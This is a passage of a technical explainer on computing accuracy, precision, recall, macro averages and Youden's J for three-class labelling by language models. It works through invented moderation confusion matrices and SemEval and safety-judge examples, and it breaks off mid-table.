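# Accuracy, Precision, Recall, F1 and AUC for Three-Class Language-Model Evaluation

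## Three-class labelling by a language model and the table of counts

Text classification means assigning each piece of text to one class from a fixed set. For example, an email may be labelled spam or not spam, and a film review positive, neutral or negative. Researchers most often report a classifier's performance using accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The definitions of these measures are fairly settled for two classes, but most of them need a further decision for three, such as how to average over the classes. That decision can change which of two classifiers scores higher. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are calculated from a table of counts called the confusion matrix. AUC also requires a numerical score for each item, in addition to its label.

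Conventional classifiers learn from a large set of texts that people have already labelled. A large language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, can label texts without such a set. The user describes the classes in a prompt, adds the text, and asks for one of the class names. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) treats this as text completion with a fixed set of permitted endings. The guide also warns that the most likely ending may not be the correct label, that companies may change a hosted model without notice, and that small changes in the prompt or settings can change the output. An evaluation therefore applies to a particular model with a particular prompt and settings, plus any code that processes its answers, and "labeller" here means that whole combination.

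### What a labeller returns

The simplest output is a hard label, which is only the name of a class. A labeller may instead return a score for each class, a number that measures how strongly it favours that class for the item. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, use models that return one probability per class, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and the hard label is the class with the largest probability. Given a rule for ties, the scores determine the label, but they cannot be recovered from it. For example, a message with probabilities 0.51 safe, 0.47 borderline and 0.02 unsafe gets the hard label "safe", and so does a message with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

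Wang and Li checked whether the discarded part is related to human judgement. They ran three models on 3,575 sentences, each of which five people had judged to be factual, the writer's opinion or a mixture. Among sentences that a model called factual, a higher probability generally went with a larger share of the five people choosing "factual". The same held for opinion. They found no comparable trend for the mixed class, which matters because a middle class of this kind is often the reason for having three classes.

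Many evaluations don't collect the model's scores. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, 2026) reviewed earlier work on language models as text classifiers and found that every study it listed had used only the label text. Without scores, those studies could report accuracy or F1 but not AUC. Scores can be obtained, for example, by asking the model for a number or reading the probabilities of its output tokens.

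A labeller can also return neither a label nor a score. *TIPS* (2026), a paper on detecting ill-posed questions, lists four such cases: an empty response, reasoning that breaks off, a response with no explicit decision, and a response with conflicting decisions. The program that reads the responses does not infer a label from the surrounding explanation. An invalid answer is any such output, including a refusal, that cannot be mapped to one of the classes.

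### Two real tasks with three classes

Three classes arise naturally in content moderation. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, from Alibaba's Qwen team (2025), describes a family of language models that label a user's request or a chatbot's reply as safe, controversial or unsafe. Safe and unsafe are for content that most people would classify that way in most settings, and controversial is for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. The generative version of Qwen3Guard writes its judgement as text in a format set by the prompt, so its output is a hard label.

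Qwen had few controversial examples to train on and made more of them by an indirect route. The team trained two models on differently balanced samples, so that one leaned towards "unsafe" and the other towards "safe", and marked as controversial the items on which the two disagreed. The middle class is then roughly the region where a strict and a lenient moderator part ways. (For tests that have only two classes, Qwen merges it into one of its neighbours.)

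The other task comes from SemEval, a series of competitions in which many teams build systems for the same language data. Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 6*, asked teams to sort politicians' answers to interview questions. The material is interviews with four US presidents, from George W. Bush to Joe Biden, cut into single question–answer pairs. Syed and Pedersen (2026), in *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, give the class definitions:

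- **Clear reply:** the answer explicitly provides the requested information.
- **Ambivalent:** the speaker gives a response, but it allows more than one interpretation, for instance because it is partial, general or deflecting.
- **Clear non-reply:** the speaker openly refuses, claims not to know, or asks for clarification.

*SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Stefan and Nisioi, 2026) quotes an ambivalent case. A journalist asks how a development changes Finland's place in the world, and the president begins by explaining the context of an earlier remark.

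The wording of these definitions matters when they are used in a prompt. The instructions in *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) place an answer that "ignores the question" under clear non-reply, but the task's own scheme places dodging, which sounds like much the same behaviour, under ambivalent. A labeller could therefore lose points for following the instructions correctly.

The five highest-ranked systems all relied mainly on prompted language models. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tzouvaras, Skianis and Voulodimos, 2026) describes the system that finished third. Two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, each answer five times, choosing among nine finer categories and ending with a compulsory field for the final label. A fixed table maps the nine categories to the three classes. If the two models disagree, Grok's answers carry five votes and Gemini's majority answer carries four.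 A last step changes Gemini's vote to "ambivalent" when Gemini's responses were long and Grok's five answers were not unanimous. For evaluation, the whole system counts as one labeller, which returns one hard label per item.

### Gold labels and class mix

An evaluator checks each label against the gold label, which is the class taken as correct for that item and usually comes from human annotators. In the SemEval task, three annotators divided the training pairs, labelling about 1,150 each, so most of the training labels presumably rest on one person's judgement. All three labelled a shared set of 317 pairs. For those pairs, the majority label was used, and an expert in political science chose the label when all three differed.

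Agreement on the shared set varied a good deal by class. Thomas and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.97 between clear reply and clear non-reply, but 0.71 between ambivalent and clear reply and 0.65 between ambivalent and clear non-reply. The organisers ask readers to treat the labels as structured human judgements, "not as indisputable ground truth". They also accept a prediction that matches any annotator's label. This is a reasonable way to treat real ambiguity, but a table of counts needs exactly one gold label for each item.

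The prevalence of a class is the share of items whose gold label is that class. In the SemEval training data ambivalent answers have a prevalence of about 59%, clear replies 31% and clear non-replies 10%. Prevalence belongs to a set of items, and it can move between sets that the same organisers built for the same task. Syed and Pedersen give the counts:

| Set | Items | Ambivalent | Clear reply | Clear non-reply |
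|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training | 3,448 | 2,040 (59.2%) | 1,052 (30.5%) | 356 (10.3%) |
| Public test | 308 | 206 (66.9%) | 79 (25.6%) | 23 (7.5%) |
| Final evaluation | 237 | 117 (49.4%) | 85 (35.8%) | 35 (14.8%) |

Clear non-replies are about twice as common in the final evaluation set as in the public test set, but the final set still has only 35.

### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table that counts the items with each combination of gold label and predicted label. With three classes, it has nine cells. Here the rows are gold labels, the columns are predicted labels, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of items with gold label $i$ and predicted label $j$. The diagonal cells, where $i = j$, count correct predictions, and each of the other six cells counts one kind of mistake.

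The row and column totals have meanings of their own. If $N$ is the number of items, then

- the prevalence of class $i$ is its row total divided by $N$, or $\sum_j n_{ij}/N$;
- the predicted share of class $j$ is its column total divided by $N$, or $\sum_i n_{ij}/N$.

A class's predicted share is the share of items that the labeller assigns to it, rightly or wrongly. It need not be close to the class's prevalence. On the public test set, 79 of the 308 answers were clear replies (25.6%), but Syed and Pedersen's system labelled 111 answers as clear replies (36.0%).

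Layouts of this table vary. The commonly used Python function *sklearn.metrics.confusion_matrix* puts gold labels in the rows. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) puts predictions there instead, so a class's prevalence is its column total. The paper calls the row total "bias"; dividing it by $N$ gives the predicted share. Reading one layout as the other swaps missed items and false alarms. The safest check is to compare the row totals with the known class sizes.

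Some authors also scale each row of the matrix to add up to 1, as Sage and Greco (2026) do in *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6*. This makes it easy to see which labels the model gave the items in each class, but a row of 23 items then looks just like a row of 206. Without the class sizes, readers can't calculate the prevalence or the predicted shares.

### An invented example: labellers A and B

Suppose a moderation team has 1,000 messages with gold labels: 800 safe, 150 borderline and 50 unsafe. The prevalences are 80%, 15% and 5%. Two labellers classify the same messages, and neither gives an invalid answer.

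**Labeller A**

| Gold label | Predicted safe | Predicted borderline | Predicted unsafe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe | 760 | 30 | 10 | 800 |
| Borderline | 60 | 75 | 15 | 150 |
| Unsafe | 10 | 15 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 830 | 120 | 50 | 1,000 |

**Labeller B**

| Gold label | Predicted safe | Predicted borderline | Predicted unsafe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe | 680 | 80 | 40 | 800 |
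| Borderline | 25 | 100 | 25 | 150 |
| Unsafe | 3 | 7 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 708 | 187 | 105 | 1,000 |

Labeller A labels most safe messages as safe, but it also labels 10 of the 50 unsafe ones as safe. Labeller B makes that mistake on only 3 unsafe messages, but it labels 40 safe messages as unsafe, compared with 10 for A. Which labeller is better depends on what the moderation team wants, and the metrics do not all rank the same one higher.

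A's predicted shares are 83%, 12% and 5%, close to the prevalences. B's are 70.8%, 18.7% and 10.5%, so B predicts "unsafe" about twice as often as it appears in the gold labels. A labels 50 messages unsafe and 50 messages are unsafe, but only 25 are in both groups, so A's matching shares don't show that it finds the right messages. Because A's row and column totals for the unsafe class are equal, they can't show whether the table's rows hold gold labels or predictions. B's totals differ, so mistaking its rows for predictions would give 105 unsafe messages in the set instead of 50, which would reveal the error.

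### One class against the rest

Precision, recall and AUC all started out as measures for two classes, one positive and one negative. The usual way to apply them to three is one-versus-rest: treat one class as positive, treat the other two together as negative, and repeat for each class. This reduces the nine cells to four counts. For A's unsafe class they are:

- **True positives:** unsafe messages that A labels unsafe. This is the diagonal cell, 25.
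- **False negatives:** unsafe messages that A labels something else. These are the other cells of the unsafe row, 10 + 15 = 25.
- **False positives:** messages that A labels unsafe although they are not. These are the other cells of the unsafe column, 10 + 15 = 25.
- **True negatives:** everything outside that row and column, 760 + 30 + 60 + 75 = 925.

The same steps give the counts for the other classes and for labeller B.

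| Labeller | Positive class | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | Safe | 760 | 70 | 40 | 130 |
| A | Borderline | 75 | 45 | 75 | 805 |
| A | Unsafe | 25 | 25 | 25 | 925 |
| B | Safe | 680 | 28 | 120 | 172 |
| B | Borderline | 100 | 87 | 50 | 763 |
| B | Unsafe | 40 | 65 | 10 | 885 |

Every mistake appears twice in these counts. An unsafe message that A labels safe is a false negative for the unsafe class and a false positive for the safe class. Over the three classes, A's false positives and false negatives therefore each total 140, the number of messages it gets wrong. For B, each total is 180.

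The reduction also loses information. "True negative" means only that neither the gold label nor the prediction was the positive class, so the prediction may still be wrong. Of A's 925 true negatives for the unsafe class, 90 are messages on which A confused safe with borderline. The count of 25 false negatives combines the 10 unsafe messages that A called safe with the 15 it called borderline. The difference would matter a great deal to a team that sends borderline messages to a human reviewer.

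## Accuracy, recall and precision when class sizes differ

Accuracy is the share of items whose predicted label matches the gold label. It equals the sum of the diagonal cells of the confusion matrix divided by the number of items:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i n_{ii}}{N}$$

Labeller A gets 760 + 75 + 25 = 860 of the 1,000 messages right, so its accuracy is 0.86. Labeller B gets 820 right, so its accuracy is 0.82. A program that always answers "safe" gets the 800 safe messages right, so its accuracy is 0.80. B's accuracy is only two percentage points higher than the program's, even though B finds 40 of the 50 unsafe messages and the program finds none.

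### Accuracy as a weighted mean of recalls

The recall of a class is the share of its items to which the labeller gives the right label, or the diagonal cell divided by the row total. Let $\pi_i$ be the prevalence of class $i$ and $R_i$ its recall. The class then has $N\pi_i$ items, and the labeller gets $N\pi_i R_i$ of them right. Adding these up over the classes and dividing by $N$ gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_i \pi_i R_i$$

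Accuracy is therefore the mean of the class recalls, weighted by prevalence. For A this is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.86. The unsafe class has a weight of 0.05, so going from finding no unsafe messages to finding all of them raises accuracy by only five percentage points. If A missed every unsafe message, its accuracy would be 0.835, still higher than B's.

*Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (Grandini, Bagli and Visani, 2020) gives an example in which a classifier has an accuracy of 0.689 on 1,550 items in four classes. The classifier gets 5 of the 62 items in one class right, so its recall for that class is 0.08. Getting all 62 right would raise accuracy only to 0.726.

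Because of the weights, accuracy can also change when the labeller does not. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* shows that, with two classes, accuracy rises with the prevalence of the class with the higher recall, and is constant only if the two recalls are equal. With three classes, accuracy is also higher on a set with more items from the class with the highest recall.

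Class proportions can change which of two models has the higher accuracy. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran several language models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful and the rest benign. GPT-5.4 mini had an accuracy of 0.856 and Qwen2.5-32B had 0.864. GPT-5.4 mini missed 19% of the harmful items and flagged 10% of the benign ones, while Qwen2.5-32B missed 9% and flagged 19%. If only 5% of items were harmful, the same error rates would give GPT-5.4 mini an accuracy of about 0.90 and Qwen2.5-32B about 0.82.

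### Recall and precision for each class

The precision of a class is the share of items predicted to be in that class that belong to it, or the diagonal cell divided by the column total. Opitz describes recall as an estimate of the probability of the predicted label given the class, and precision as an estimate of the probability of the class given the predicted label.

| Class | Recall, A | Recall, B | Precision, A | Precision, B |
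|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe | 0.950 | 0.850 | 0.916 | 0.960 |
| Borderline | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.535 |
| Unsafe | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.381 |

Suppose the moderation team publishes whatever the labeller calls safe, sends whatever it calls borderline to a human reviewer, and deletes whatever it calls unsafe. The figures then have practical meanings:

- **Safe:** A lets 95% of the safe messages through at once and B lets 85% through. Of the messages that the team publishes without review, 8.4% should not have gone straight through under A and 4.0% under B. Most of these are borderline rather than unsafe.
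- **Borderline:** The reviewer sees half of the borderline messages under A and two-thirds under B. The reviewer's queue is 62.5% borderline under A and 53.5% under B, and the rest is there by mistake.
- **Unsafe:** The team deletes half of the unsafe messages under A and 80% under B. Half of A's deletions are correct, but about six in ten of B's are not.

B uses the labels "borderline" and "unsafe" more often than A, and has higher recall and lower precision for both. It uses "safe" less often, and has lower recall and higher precision for that label. This trade-off is common, but a better labeller can improve both recall and precision. The program that always answers "safe" has a recall of 1 for safe messages and 0 for the other two classes. Its precision for "safe" is 0.80, which is the prevalence of safe messages, and its precision for the other two labels is undefined because it never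 uses them.

### Why micro averages equal accuracy

Some papers report micro precision, micro recall or micro F1 as well as accuracy. A micro average pools the one-versus-rest counts across classes before computing the measure. Opitz and Grandini et al. both prove that all three micro averages equal accuracy in ordinary three-class labelling.

Let $T$ be the number of items that the labeller gets right. Each of these is a true positive for its own class and for no other, so the pooled true positives are $T$. Since every mistake appears twice in the one-versus-rest counts, the pooled false negatives and the pooled false positives are both $N - T$, and

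$$\text{micro precision} = \text{micro recall} = \frac{T}{T + (N - T)} = \frac{T}{N} = \text{accuracy}$$

Micro F1 also has the same value, because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the harmonic mean of two equal numbers is that number. For A, all three are 860/(860 + 140) = 0.86. A results table with separate columns for accuracy and micro F1 lists the same number twice.

The proof requires every item to have one gold label and exactly one of the three predicted labels. The identity fails if an answer is invalid, as a later section explains. The proof also requires all three classes to be pooled. If an evaluator pools only borderline and unsafe, A has 100 true positives, 70 false positives and 100 false negatives, so its micro precision is 0.588 and its micro recall is 0.500.

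Pooled one-versus-rest accuracy does not equal ordinary accuracy, because the two-class formula also counts true negatives as correct, and with three classes there are many of these. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) shows that with $m$ classes the pooled figure is $1 - 2(1 - \text{accuracy})/m$. For A this is 0.907 instead of 0.86. The figure for a single class can be even higher. A's one-versus-rest accuracy for the unsafe class is 0.95, the same as that of a labeller that never uses the label "unsafe".

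### The running example with equal classes

Now suppose the team has 800 messages of each class and A's error rates within each class stay the same. For example, A still labels 40% of the borderline messages safe, so the count in that cell grows from 60 to 320.

**Labeller A, equal classes**

| Gold label | Predicted safe | Predicted borderline | Predicted unsafe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
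| Safe | 760 | 30 | 10 | 800 |
| Borderline | 320 | 400 | 80 | 800 |
| Unsafe | 160 | 240 | 400 | 800 |
| Total | 1,240 | 670 | 490 | 2,400 |

A's recalls are still 0.95, 0.50 and 0.50, but its accuracy falls from 0.86 to 1,560/2,400 = 0.65. The classes are now the same size, so each recall has equal weight and accuracy is their plain mean (macro recall, covered in the next section). The same calculation gives B an accuracy of 0.77, well above A's. The program that labels every message "safe" drops to 0.33. If borderline messages stay three times as common as unsafe ones, as in the original set, A and B have equal accuracy when exactly two-thirds of the messages are safe. A is more accurate when the safe share is larger, and B is more accurate when it is smaller.

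A's precision changes for every class:

| Class | Precision, original mix | Precision, equal classes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe | 0.916 | 0.613 |
| Borderline | 0.625 | 0.597 |
| Unsafe | 0.500 | 0.816 |

There are now 16 times as many unsafe messages, so the true positives for the unsafe class rise from 25 to 400. The false positives rise only from 25 to 90, because the number of safe messages is unchanged and the number of borderline messages has grown about fivefold. A is no better at recognising unsafe messages than before. Its precision for the unsafe class would still be 0.82 on a benchmark with equal classes, although half of its unsafe labels are wrong on the team's own messages.

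### Projecting precision to a new class mix

These changes follow from Bayes' rule, which relates the chance of a class given a label to the chance of the label given the class:

$$P(\text{gold} = j \mid \text{predicted} = j) = \frac{P(\text{predicted} = j \mid \text{gold} = j)\; P(\text{gold} = j)}{P(\text{predicted} = j)}$$

In words, precision equals recall times prevalence, divided by predicted share. Let $c_{ij}$ be the share of class $i$'s items that get label $j$, so that $c_{jj}$ is the recall $R_j$. If these shares stay fixed and the prevalences become $\pi'_i$, the new precision is

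$$\text{precision}'_j = \frac{R_j\,\pi'_j}{q'_j}, \qquad q'_j = \sum_i \pi'_i\, c_{ij}$$

where $q'_j$ is the new predicted share. For A's unsafe class with equal prevalences, the predicted share is (0.0125 + 0.10 + 0.50)/3 = 0.204, and the precision is 0.50 × 0.333/0.204 = 0.816, as in the table.

Opitz gives this formula and notes that the new predicted share needs no gold labels, since an evaluator can run the labeller on the new items and count its predictions. The evaluator still has to estimate the new prevalence, for example from a small annotated sample. If the counted share differs clearly from the share implied by the old error rates, either the prevalence estimate is wrong or the error rates have changed. The projection does not work in reverse, because old precision figures are not enough to work out recall on new data.

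When a class is very rare, its precision depends mostly on false positives. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. If that share is 0.1% and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, about half of its flags are wrong. The formula gives a precision of 0.47 at a recall of 0.90, and only 0.50 at a recall of 1. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives while keeping recall acceptable.

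Another version of the formula can go wrong with three classes. *Classifier comparison using precision* (2016) calculates precision from recall, the new prevalence and specificity, which is the share of negative items labelled negative. In one-versus-rest form, A's specificity for the unsafe class is 925/950 = 0.974. With that specificity and a prevalence of one-third, the two-class formula gives a precision of 0.905, but the correct value is 0.816. Specificity has fallen to 0.944 because borderline messages now make up half of the "rest" instead of 16%, and A mislabels 10% of them as unsafe, compared with 1.25% of safe messages.

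Prati and de Faria prove in general that each row of the confusion matrix, expressed as shares of the row total, does not depend on the class mix, but one-versus-rest specificity depends on the relative sizes of the other classes. In their example, one class stays at half of all items while the other two move from a quarter each to one-eighth and three-eighths. Precision for the first class falls from 6/7 to 4/5, although its prevalence and the classifier are unchanged. A three-class projection should therefore use the whole confusion matrix or a new count of the share of items predicted to be in the class.

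Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, provide data for testing a projection. They had Qwen2.5-7B judge online comments one at a time, first on a dataset in which 10.8% were toxic and then on a version balanced by discarding non-toxic comments. Precision rose from 0.47 to 0.88, while recall barely changed, from 0.945 to 0.931. Applying the formula to the results from the first dataset predicts a precision of 0.88 on the balanced one. On their hate-speech data, however, the same model's recall rose from 0.705 to 0.788 after balancing. Discarding only non-hateful sentences cannot change recall, so something besides the class mix must have differed.

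### When error rates do not carry over

The projection assumes that the labeller makes each kind of mistake at the same rate within each class as before. This assumption is reasonable if the new set contains the same sort of safe, borderline and unsafe messages in different proportions. It fails if the messages within a class are harder to label or of a different kind.

Medical researchers call this variation between settings the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, report that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower recall and higher specificity where the disease is rare. One reason, according to *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, is that recall depends on how advanced the cases are. When prevalence and error rates change together in this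 way, a formula that updates only the prevalence gives the wrong answer.

Some unsafe messages are also harder to detect than others. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that language-model moderators did well on overtly unsafe content and far worse on implicit language. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), GPT-5.2 had a recall of 0.35 on graphic violence in one dataset. The recall of a broad class is the average recall for the kinds of content in it, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a labeller finds 35% of graphic violence and 90% of all other unsafe content. Its recall for the unsafe class is 0.845 if graphic violence makes up a tenth of the class, and 0.625 if it makes up half.

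A judge's error rate can differ between the models it judges, even when the questions are identical. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Mistral Large to judge two other models' reasoning on the same biology questions. When the answer was correct, the judge accepted the reasoning 98.8% of the time for Qwen 2.5 but only 74.6% for Gemma 3.

That matters for anyone who estimates the new prevalence from the labeller's own output. With two classes, solving the predicted-share equation for prevalence gives $\pi' = (q' - f)/(R - f)$, where $f$ is the false-positive rate. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, and it too needs stable error rates. Gemma 3 was actually about 5 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's uncorrected verdicts put it about 13 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models' results using error rates measured on Qwen 2.5's answers,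 the estimated deficit grew to 33 points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same correction for pairs of review comments. The set used to measure the judge's error rates had no pairs in which humans wrote both comments, and the paper calls the assumption that the rates carry over to such pairs "plausible but untested".

When one prompt contains many items, a language model's recall can depend on the class mix. Ghorbanpour and Fraser also gave Llama 3 numbered lists of sentences and asked it to pick out the harmful ones. Its recall rose as the harmful share of the list increased from 5% to 50%. In that setup the class mix is part of the model's input, so recall measured on a balanced list overstates recall on a mostly harmless one.

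The surest way to find out whether error rates have changed is to measure them again on gold-labelled items from the new population. Dobi and colleagues do this by sending human reviewers a random subsample of the items the model labels each day. They warn against convenience samples, which misstate the error rates if high-risk content is also harder to judge. But a random subsample of everyday traffic may contain very few items of a rare class, so recall for that class can remain uncertain even when the overall sample is large.

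## Macro recall and macro precision

Macro recall is the unweighted mean of the class recalls, and macro precision is the unweighted mean of the class precisions. Balanced accuracy is another name for macro recall. With $m$ classes, and with $P_i$ for the precision of class $i$,

$$\text{macro recall} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i R_i, \qquad \text{macro precision} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i P_i$$

Labeller A's macro recall is (0.950 + 0.500 + 0.500)/3 = 0.650. The same calculation on the other recalls and precisions gives this table:

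| Measure | A | B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 0.860 | 0.820 |
| Macro recall | 0.650 | 0.772 |
| Macro precision | 0.680 | 0.625 |

Labeller B has the higher macro recall because it finds more of the borderline and unsafe messages, and those two classes make up two-thirds of the average. It has the lower macro precision because a larger share of its "borderline" and "unsafe" labels are wrong.

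Opitz explains that macro recall estimates the chance that the labeller gets an item right when we pick a class at random and then an item from that class. Macro precision estimates the same chance when we pick a label at random and then an item that received it. Neither procedure samples messages as they occur in ordinary traffic, where four in five are safe.

### What a change of class mix does

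Accuracy equals macro recall when all classes are the same size, so A's 0.65 and B's 0.77 on the equal-class set are also their macro recalls. These values hold at any class mix as long as the error rates within each class stay the same. Macro precision can change with the class mix even when those error rates don't.

| Measure | Original mix | Equal classes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Macro recall, A | 0.650 | 0.650 |
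| Macro recall, B | 0.772 | 0.772 |
| Macro precision, A | 0.680 | 0.675 |
| Macro precision, B | 0.625 | 0.771 |

A's macro precision barely changes because a 0.32 rise in its precision for "unsafe" happens to offset a 0.30 fall in its precision for "safe". B's macro precision rises by 0.15, which puts it well ahead of A. A's lead in macro precision on the original set came from the class mix. That set had so many safe messages that they accounted for 40 of B's 65 false "unsafe" labels.

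The shift can be much larger. Opitz shows that for some confusion matrices, changing the class mix can move macro precision by almost $1 - 1/m$, which is two-thirds with three classes. One remedy, which Opitz calls prevalence calibration, is to rescale the confusion matrix to equal class sizes before computing precision. The calibrated figure is comparable across datasets, but it describes a hypothetical dataset with equal classes. A moderation team that wants to know what share of its deletions are mistaken needs the precision at its own class mix.

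### Opitz's five properties

Opitz compares metrics by five properties, which the table puts in plain words.

| Property | Meaning | Accuracy | Macro recall | Macro precision |
|---|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Monotonicity | One more correct prediction never lowers the score, and one more mistake never raises it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Class sensitivity | The effect of a correct or wrong prediction can depend on the classes involved | No | Yes | Yes |
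| Class decomposability | The score is an unweighted mean of one figure per class | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prevalence invariance | Resizing the classes leaves the score unchanged if error rates within each class are fixed | No | Yes | No |
| Chance correction | The number of classes alone fixes a ceiling on what guessing can score | No | Yes | Yes |

Macro recall and macro precision correct for chance in the sense that, with three classes, a program that ignores the text and gives each label with a fixed probability gets 1/3 on both. Its recall for each class is the probability of that label, and its precision for each label is the prevalence of that class. Each set of three values adds up to 1, so each average is 1/3. The accuracy of such a program can be higher, and the program that always answers "safe" gets 0.80.

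The definition of macro precision also doesn't cover that program, because two of its three precisions are undefined. Counting them as zero gives a macro precision of 0.267, while leaving them out gives 0.80. A paper should state which rule it uses.

Macro recall has all five properties, but it isn't the best metric for every purpose. None of the five concerns how often the labeller is right on the data at hand, which is what accuracy measures. Opitz declines to call any metric the best, and suggests reporting accuracy and macro recall together, plus the recall of each class when there are only a few classes.

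### A stricter average of the recalls

In macro recall, a high recall in one class can make up for a low recall in another. *Mathematical Characterization of Better-than-Random Multiclass Models* (Foulle, 2025) gives an example with nine items, three per class, in which the classifier gets every item of one class wrong. The recalls are 0, 0.67 and 1, so the macro recall is 0.56, above the 0.33 that guessing would give.

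The geometric mean of the recalls penalizes such a classifier more. With three classes, it is the cube root of their product, so it is zero whenever any recall is zero. It also has all five of Opitz's properties, although a guesser reaches the maximum of 1/3 only by using the three labels equally often. The geometric mean is 0.619 for A and 0.768 for B, compared with arithmetic means of 0.650 and 0.772. The difference is larger for A because its recalls are further apart.

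Averaging recalls with a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic mean can change a ranking. Opitz rescored a 2017 SemEval contest on labelling tweets as positive, neutral or negative. The organisers had decided the contest by macro recall, which is the arithmetic mean. One of the two joint winners had recalls of 0.878, 0.514 and 0.652, and the system in fifth place had 0.698, 0.640 and 0.668. The winner was ahead on macro recall, 0.681 to 0.669, but slightly behind on the geometric mean, 0.665 to 0.668.

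### Balanced accuracy for choosing a judge

Developers often use a language model as a judge to label other models' responses, for example to find out which of several chatbots breaks a safety policy most often. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Meta, argues that developers should choose the judge with the highest balanced accuracy.

Their argument starts from two classes. Let $\pi$ be the true share of responses that break the policy, $R$ the judge's recall for them, and $f$ the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. The share that the judge flags is, on average,

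$$q = R\pi + f(1-\pi) = f + (R - f)\,\pi$$

If the true shares of two chatbots differ by $\Delta\pi$, the reported shares differ by $(R - f)\,\Delta\pi$. The slope $R - f$ is Youden's J, an index proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It equals recall plus specificity minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1, so the reported difference equals the true one. A judge that flags at random has a J of 0, so the reported difference is zero. With two classes, balanced accuracy is $(J + 1)/2$, so the two measures rank judges the same way.

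Collot and colleagues illustrate this with two judges on 1,000 gold-labelled responses, of which 8.3% are violations. One judge is strict and flags many responses, and the other is more lenient.

| Judge | Recall | Specificity | J | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Lenient | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The lenient judge has higher accuracy because more than nine in ten responses are acceptable. For two chatbots with true violation shares of 5% and 10%, the strict judge would report about 17.6% and 20.6%, and the lenient one about 10.0% and 12.4%. The strict judge preserves more of the five-point difference (3.1 points against 2.5), but its figures are further from the true shares, so a high J does not justify publishing a judge's raw percentages.

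The slope argument also ignores sampling noise, which weakens it. In another of the paper's examples, one judge has a recall of 0.25 and wrongly flags 2.5% of acceptable responses, while a second has a recall of 0.20 and never flags an acceptable response. Collot and colleagues call the first judge better because its J is 0.225, compared with 0.20 for the second. If each judge labels 1,000 responses from a chatbot with a 10% violation share and 1,000 from one with 20%, the first judge's expected gap between the chatbots' flag rates is 2.25 percentage points, or 2.1 times its standard error of 1.05 points. The second judge's expected gap is 2.0 points, or 2.6 times its standard error of 0.76 points. The second judge is therefore more likely to put these two chatbots in the right order, despite its lower J, because false flags add noise as well as bias.

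A simulation in the paper includes sampling noise. Each of its 100,000 scenarios has three judges and five chatbots with violation shares between 1% and 50%. Every judge labels a sample from each chatbot, and the best judge is the one that orders the most pairs of chatbots correctly. The simulation separately uses each metric to pick a judge based on a gold-labelled set.

| Metric used to pick the judge | Picks the best judge | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
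|---|---:|---:|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Balanced accuracy performs best in the simulation, but the margins depend on an unrealistic pool of judges. The simulation draws each judge's recall and false-positive rate independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, so half of the judges flag acceptable responses more readily than violations. No developer would shortlist such judges. Much of balanced accuracy's advantage may come from avoiding them, so the results are weak evidence about how well it chooses between two competent judges. The main text also reports 200 responses per chatbot and 800 gold labels, while the appendix reports 2,000 of each for the same results. The appendix does report that balanced accuracy had the smallest average loss at every sample size and level of class imbalance tried.

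### Youden's J with three classes

Collot and colleagues extend the recommendation to several classes by computing J for each class against the rest and averaging. They call the result macro J and relate it to balanced accuracy as follows:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{m-1}{m}\times\text{macro J} + \frac{1}{m}$$

With two classes this reduces to the relation above. With three it generally fails when the classes differ in size, as labeller A shows:

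| Class | Recall | False-positive rate, original mix | J, original mix | False-positive rate, equal classes | J, equal classes |
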